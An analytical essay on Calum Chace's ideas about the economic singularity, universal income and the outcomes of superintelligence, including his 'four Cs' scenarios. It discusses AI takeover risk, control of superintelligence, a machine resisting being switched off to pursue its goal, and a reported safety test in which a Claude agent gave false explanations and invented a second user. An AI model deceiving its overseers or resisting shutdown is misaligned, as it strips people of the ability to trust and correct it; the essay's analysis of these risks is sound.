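Suppose 100 people earn $50,000 each, or $5 million in total. Machines then take most of the work, leaving 90 people with $10,000 each and ten owners with $900,000 each. The median income has fallen by 80%, but total income has nearly doubled to $9.9 million. If the owners spend their money, businesses as a whole can take in more than before, although they will sell fewer family cars and more yachts.

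Rich people tend to save more of their income, so this condition may not hold. If the 90 spend everything they have, the owners must spend about 46% of their income to keep total spending at $5 million. Saving need not reduce demand if the money pays for new machines and buildings. But demand falls if the owners hoard their money or see nothing worth building because so few people can afford to buy anything.

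Hanson is therefore right that contraction is not inevitable. A severe recession still seems likely if the jobs disappear within months, as Chace expects, because wages would stop long before businesses had adapted to serving a few rich customers. Even a growing economy could be unfair or unstable. Hanson grants that the outcome might be "ethically lamentable" and that the political system may have problems.

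His reply also undermines an argument that Chace made later. In the Forbes article, Chace suggests that the owners will accept heavy taxes because the alternative is to retreat to fortified islands while everyone else starves, and their machines would be useless without customers. But the owners could still use the machines to grow food and build houses for themselves, and they could trade with one another. Fear of the hungry majority is a better reason for them to pay, at least until machines can also serve as guards and soldiers.

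### From the death of capitalism to luxury capitalism

Chace at first announced the end of capitalism, but by the third edition of *The Economic Singularity* he wanted to keep it. In the 2025 article he considers nationalizing the machines but objects that wholly socialized economies perform badly, and that a global body, rather than a few governments, would have to own them. He would leave the machines with "oligarchs" at first and tax the owners enough to give everyone on the planet a generous income. He does not explain how a poor country would tax owners who live abroad.

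The Future of Life Institute's *From Peak Horse to Peak Human* (2025), a podcast episode with Chace, covers luxury capitalism and a "universal generous income". Two months later he again called universality a bad idea, so of the two adjectives only "generous" fits his view.

Chace writes in *The substitutive effect* that transfers from the wealthy "need not be onerous" if everything people need for a very good standard of living is cheap enough. He expects automation to remove the cost of labour, solar power to bring the cost of energy close to zero, and AI to make production more efficient.

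Low prices alone do not redistribute anything, since a person with no income cannot pay even a low price. The plan works only if output grows much faster than people's needs. Suppose 100 people each need 40 units of goods a year to live comfortably, or 4,000 units in total. That is 80% of output if the machines produce 5,000 units, but only 8% if they produce 50,000, a share the machines' owners might accept giving up.

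Chace writes that twenty years earlier not even a rich person could listen to whatever piece of music they fancied, and now that costs $10 a month. He wants a "Clothify" and a "Constructify" to do the same for clothes and buildings. But unlike a streamed song, every coat needs material and can be worn by only one person at a time. Chace acknowledges this difference and replies that more and more of what we value is digital. Clothes could probably still become very cheap. Housing is harder, because land makes up much of the price of a home in expensive cities. People who no longer commute could move somewhere cheaper, which makes the property crash in Chace's story fairly plausible for office districts but not for beachfront property.

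### Wood's six responses

On dw2, Wood, Chace's podcast co-host, lists six possible responses to the economic singularity: disbelieve, accept, resist, steer, simplify and enhance. People who disbelieve deny that the jobs will go, while those who accept try to join the few who profit. Wood warns that people who accept may overrate their skills and have to watch friends and relatives fall behind. He asks readers to compare a society where five people in a thousand live extremely well with one where everyone lives well, without knowing which person they would be. Almost anyone would choose the second, though Wood admits this does not prove it is possible.

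Resisting means passing laws to keep machines out of jobs, as societies once did to keep children out of factories. Wood thinks the comparison fails because factory owners had less and less need of children, while robots keep getting more useful. Steering is a milder approach, favored by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who wants developers to build AI that makes workers more capable instead of replacing them, so that workers keep their bargaining power. Wood objects that this too would mean worse, more expensive products, and that every country would have to cooperate, since firms that held back would lose to competitors that didn't.

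People who simplify would live with less technology, as the Amish do. Wood expects them to want modern medicine eventually and to have nothing to trade for it. He may dismiss this option too quickly, because people no company will hire can still grow food and build houses for one another if they have land and tools. They would be poor compared with the machine owners, but being able to do this makes mass starvation less likely.

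Wood's own choice, "enhance", is to change how society shares what machines produce while keeping the freedoms that make markets innovative. Chace's luxury capitalism also fits this option. The two men differ more over timing. Chace wants governments to plan now, but he has not worried much about winning support for a UBI, because he expects people to accept it once the need is obvious. Wood wants to start helping people automation has already left behind, because social turmoil could make a new settlement much harder to reach. He has suggested introducing a UBI in stages, starting with a very small payment funded by taxes on financial transactions and greenhouse gases. If many jobs disappear suddenly, Wood's approach is safer, because a government that already pays everyone a little can raise the amount quickly.

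## The technological singularity and the possible outcomes of superintelligence

In *Surviving AI*, Chace asks whether people can build an AGI, when they might do it, and whether it will be safe. He thinks the first question is closest to being answered, because evolution has already produced human-level intelligence.

### Can anyone build an AGI?

Engineers should in principle be able to match evolution, because they can aim at a goal and drop a bad design at once, while evolution keeps whichever random changes happen to help. Even critics accept the argument's starting point, that thinking minds exist. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about Bostrom's book, lists this "simple observation" as the first of his premises. But the argument does not show when engineers might succeed, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

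Chace adds a comparison with flight. People tried for ages to fly by copying birds, and succeeded only when they stopped copying them. Planes now go further and faster than birds, although scientists still don't fully understand how birds fly. Engineers may likewise not need to understand the brain before they can match it.

Chace told Roell about two routes to superintelligence. One is to keep improving today's systems, above all deep learning, which becomes far more useful with billions of examples than with millions. The other is to slice a brain very thinly, map its 85 billion neurons and rebuild the network in a computer. Each neuron is itself a small computer, and Chace cites an estimate that the brain performs 10²¹ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2015 managed about 3 × 10¹⁶. If computing power doubled every 18 months, machines would close that gap in about 22 years,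 but faster chips would not solve the problem of scanning a brain. The first route has progressed much further since then.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He has a point that its possibility is unproven, since brains prove only that human-level intelligence can exist. But a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, so it would be surprising if human intelligence were the upper limit. The lack of a design is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the abilities of current language models emerged from training without anyone designing them in detail.

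### A year of thought in sixteen seconds

Chace expects superintelligence soon after AGI, partly because signals travel two million times faster in a computer than in a neuron. A mind running two million times faster would do a year's thinking in about 16 seconds.

That would be right if thinking consisted only of sending signals along wires. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second covers a centimetre in a tenth of a millisecond, but takes roughly a millisecond to cross the gap to the next neuron, so most of the time is spent on the crossing. A computer has to replace the crossing, and everything else a neuron does, with arithmetic, so its speed depends on how much arithmetic it can do.

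Chace also estimates that a computer performing 10²¹ operations a second would run the copied brain at normal human speed. Running it two million times faster would require 2 × 10²⁷ operations a second. Reaching that would take 21 more doublings in computing speed, or about 31 years at the old pace, so the first copied brain would probably think no faster than its owner did.

Less extreme speeds would still matter. A mind running 100 times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in under four days. An AI that doesn't imitate neurons may also need far less arithmetic for each thought.

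A better reason to expect a fast transition comes from a 1964 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, which jefftk (2026) discusses in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Newport dismisses it as a trope futurists have repeated since the 1960s, but its age doesn't make it wrong. The main uncertainty is whether improvements get harder to find. Progress compounds without limit if each generation of machines is 10% better than the last, but if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines level off about 20% above where they started.

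### When it might happen

In 2015 Chace expected AGI in four to eight decades, between 2055 and 2095, which was a fairly ordinary view. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) reports estimates for superintelligence from a few decades to a couple of centuries, with many researchers thinking it could come by 2075. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose work first persuaded Chace that intelligent machines might come soon, predicted AGI for 2029, but Chace thought him too optimistic.

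Chace does not seem to have published a new date for AGI, but his later statements imply an earlier one. In his 2026 discussion paper, he treats 2040 as a plausible date for the economic singularity, and in 2025 he told the Future of Life Institute that superintelligence might follow in five minutes or ten years. Together these statements put superintelligence between 2040 and 2050, before the earliest date he gave in 2015.

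Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, thinks there is much less time. In Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He called the chance "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

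A week later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at nearer 10% than 1%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He put the chance of superintelligence within that year at "maybe" a third unless the industry slows. A steady 10% a year would total only 27% over three years, so the coin-flip estimate assumes that the risk rises. These are one person's judgements, but Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and has no obvious interest in alarming people about OpenAI's products.

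Surveys of experts don't settle the timing. The Week's *The god in the machine* cites 2,778 researchers who gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks by 2047. *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey that gave the same odds of all jobs being automated by 2116. Both figures appear to come from the same 2023 survey. They can't both be right, since a machine that beat people at every task could do every job. The 69-year difference mostly shows how much the answers depend on how the question is worded. Chace's 2015 range now looks too late unless progress stalls.

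### Very good or very bad

Chace told Roell that the outcome would probably be either very good or very bad. A friendly superintelligence could end poverty and ageing. An unfriendly one could kill us without hating us or taking any interest in us, because people can live only within a narrow range of conditions. For example, we would die if it changed the mix of gases in the air, whatever its reason.

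Chace's best-known example, which comes from Bostrom, is a paperclip manufacturer that builds the first AGI and gives it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AGI works out that people are made of atoms it could use, turns them into paperclips, and then starts converting the planets. In his other example, the machine is given a kinder goal, to make all humans happy. It does exactly what its makers asked by putting each person in a small coffin, feeding them through a drip and stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains forever.

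Chace also thinks a superintelligence might reflect on its goals and replace them, which seems to make the paperclip scenario less likely. But a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to keep that goal, because changing it would mean fewer paperclips. It would have a reason to change the goal only if doing so served some other goal it had.

The claim that middle outcomes are unlikely is harder to defend. Chace often compares our future to that of chimpanzees, which are neither extinct nor godlike and whose survival depends entirely on human decisions. He also imagines another middle outcome, in which a superintelligence leaves to enjoy the universe while people stay on Earth, "a bit limited". Other middle outcomes depend on who controls the superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list concentrated power and the permanent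 lock-in of one set of values as challenges separate from an AI takeover. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence might keep everyone alive and fairly comfortable, but without any freedom.

*Surviving AI* also contains a hopeful argument, that "intelligence brings enlightenment and enlightenment brings benevolence". People have generally become less cruel as they have learned more, and Chace notes that no other carnivore can gather in groups of more than about a dozen without a serious fight. According to Field, Hinton replies that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. People also needed each other's help and feared each other's revenge, which gave them reasons to become kinder that a superintelligence would lack.

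Humans' treatment of weaker species is a worse sign. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that smarter and better organized newcomers usually rebuild an environment for their own ends, and that the weaker party loses control over what happens even if nobody is hostile to it. This argument is stronger than the one from enlightenment, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. But the newcomers in history brought their own goals, whereas people have some influence over an AI's goals.

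### Friendly AI, robot laws and merging

Friendly AI is the attempt to use that influence, and Chace thinks it is very hard because nobody can say exactly what would always be good for people. People disagree about wellbeing, and most have goals that conflict even with their own other goals. Even a perfect list of today's values would go out of date, and Chace points out that neither people nor the superintelligence would want to be stuck forever with 21st-century morality.

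Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Chace's objection that a robot would never finish calculating the consequences isn't decisive, because the robot could stop after a second and act on its best guess, as people do. The word "harm" is a worse problem, because a robot that took it to mean pain or injury could obey the law by putting everyone in the happiness coffins.

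People could also become smarter themselves. Chace reports Elon Musk's view that people must not let machines become much smarter than humans, and can prevent it only by partly merging with them. In *Catastrophe and consent*, Wood and Chace distinguish merging to keep control from merging because a superintelligence allows it. Chace hopes for the second kind, in which people upload their minds, but it can't protect anyone from a superintelligence that already exists. Merging to keep control has to happen before a superintelligence exists, and the brain would then be much slower than the machine it had merged with.

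In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Chace includes the comparison in *Surviving AI*. In *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence*, a 2023 podcast episode, he and Wood discuss his answer, which compares our situation to travelling to Mars without knowing what we will breathe when we get there. This is the better analogy, because a crew needs air on the first day. Ng's analogy also depended on the danger being remote, which is much harder to believe in 2026.

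### The four Cs

Chace's essay *The Four Cs*, written soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, sets out four scenarios for superintelligence: cease, control, catastrophe and consent.

"Cease" means that everyone stops developing advanced AI for good. Chace thinks the West and China might manage this for a time, but that falling costs would eventually bring the technology within reach of rogue states, criminal gangs and billionaires. A single breach would be enough to defeat the ban. If the chance of a breach were only 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 63%.

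Even a ban that failed after 50 years would have given safety researchers that time to work. Bess argues that people should not build such machines at all. Christiano, who wants a more limited measure, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, which he thinks might take six to twelve months. Gus Docker, who interviewed Chace for the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that countries have coordinated on emissions and nuclear weapons.

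Chace replied that only a disaster could bring about a moratorium, and that some people would still ignore it. National rivalry supports his doubts. The RAND paper that Clark (2026) summarizes in *Import AI 473* advises the United States on how to secure a geopolitical advantage on the way to superintelligence. But it also recommends building technology to verify possible agreements, and no ban could work without that technology.

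"Control" means constraining a superintelligence forever, even as it gets smarter. Chace asks how an ant could control a human, and Hinton compares controlling a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. In the 2025 interview, Chace also counts alignment as control, which means giving the machine goals that suit people before it becomes too powerful. The ant comparison is a good argument against constraint but a much weaker one against alignment, because a machine that already wants what we want has no reason to resist. Hinton himself has suggested giving AI a "maternal instinct", according to Futurism, and babies get a great deal from adults who are far more intelligent than they are.

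Chace and Wood concluded that controlling a superintelligence looks impossible if it has volition, a will of its own. They considered building one without volition, but even a machine told only to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Someone might also add volition in the hope of better performance.

Current systems already show a little of this. Field relates Christiano's account of a safety test in which a software maintainer objected to a Claude agent's request, and the agent gave false explanations and invented a second user to support it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues on its podcast for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control. That option doesn't fit neatly under any of the four Cs, because the tools could be very useful without together forming a superintelligence.

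In a "catastrophe", a superintelligence dislikes us, fears us or is indifferent to us, and changes the world in a way that kills us. Chace rejects the view that this is almost inevitable, because nobody knows what such a machine would want. In 2025 he argued that it would make itself invulnerable before revealing itself and would then have no reason to wipe anyone out. He allows that it might see people as a nasty virus or want to stop them building a rival, but calls both very unlikely. The danger of a rival deserves more weight, because Chace writes in *Surviving AI* that the first superintelligence may act to prevent competitors. His argument also addresses only machines that feel threatened, and so doesn't cover the paperclip maker, which would kill people without fearing them.

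"Consent" refers to the machine's consent. The superintelligence decides that people are harmless and of some value, lets them live and perhaps helps them flourish. The word is apt because it makes clear that the machine would be in charge. Chace and Wood preferred "consent" to "celebration" in 2023, but by 2025 Chace was using "celebration" himself.

### A conscious superintelligence

In the 2025 interview, Chace arranged the scenarios in a grid, with people bringing about cease or control and machines bringing about catastrophe or celebration. He called cease the bad outcome of the first pair because people would lose everything a friendly superintelligence could give them, although he thinks stopping would be sensible. He now considers both cease and control impossible. In 2015, he was hopeful because the outcome depended "largely" on people. He is still an optimist, but he now relies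 mainly on a superintelligence being friendly.

Chace once thought people could do nothing to influence the outcome of superintelligence. He now believes they might improve their chances by making the superintelligence conscious, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Joscha Bach. A conscious machine would know what suffering and joy are like, so it might have empathy for other conscious beings. Chace compares this to the way people respond to the consciousness they see in a dog's eyes.

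The analogy is not very reassuring, since people who love dogs also eat pigs. Knowing what pain feels like doesn't make anyone want to prevent it, and a torturer depends on that knowledge. Chace admits that a conscious machine might despise us more, or regard consciousness as a curse and relieve us of it. He counts about 80 theories of how consciousness arises, and there is no reliable test for it. If machines became conscious, people might enslave and kill them without realizing it. Chace also has a stake in the idea, because he co-founded Conscium, a company that studies machine consciousness and sells tests of AI agents. Consciousness might help a little, but a machine's goals seem much more important.

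### Two events or one?

Over the years, Chace has narrowed the gap he expects between the two singularities. He told Cocking in *Can we survive AI?* that before 1999 he thought intelligent machines were millennia away, though in 1980 he had written that machines would take over most work within a few years. In 2015 he expected the economic singularity "well before" the technological one. By 2025 he put the gap at between zero and ten years, and admitted he goes "round in circles" on the question.

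If doing every job requires AGI, the two singularities more or less coincide, because Chace expects AGI to become superintelligence quickly. He replies that people are social and emotional as well as working animals, so a machine could do everything they do for money without matching them in every way. He suspects that common sense and advanced forms of volition will come last. But his 2026 paper gives the lack of common sense as the main reason machines can't yet take our jobs. That leaves only volition to separate the two singularities, and an employer who wants an agent to run a department unsupervised may want it to have some volition too.

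Because AI research is a paid job, the economic singularity on Chace's strictest definition can't happen until machines do AI research better than people. By then, Good's intelligence explosion could already have begun. The two events could more easily happen at different times on his looser definition, in which machines take most jobs but leave the hardest ones. Even on that definition, the technological singularity could come first if machines learn to do AI research before they learn jobs such as plumbing.

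The events of 2026 make that order look more plausible. Systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of results in mathematics in about a month, as Constantin reports, while most people still had jobs. An episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, suggests this is because AI systems do much better at clean tasks than at messy ones, such as managing a real café with its staff, suppliers and paperwork. A computer can check a proof, so a system can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works, which isn't possible when dealing with an angry supplier.

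None of this refutes Chace yet, because an AI that surpasses human mathematicians but can't run a café is not an AGI. But much of AI research is more like mathematics than café management, because researchers can often measure whether a change has improved a model. Firms also take time to adopt new AI capabilities. Lockwood quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2026 that AI able to do most or all jobs is probably much less than five years away, but might take another one to five years to spread through office work. AI companies would be among the first to use it, so an intelligence explosion could begin before most offices had adopted it.
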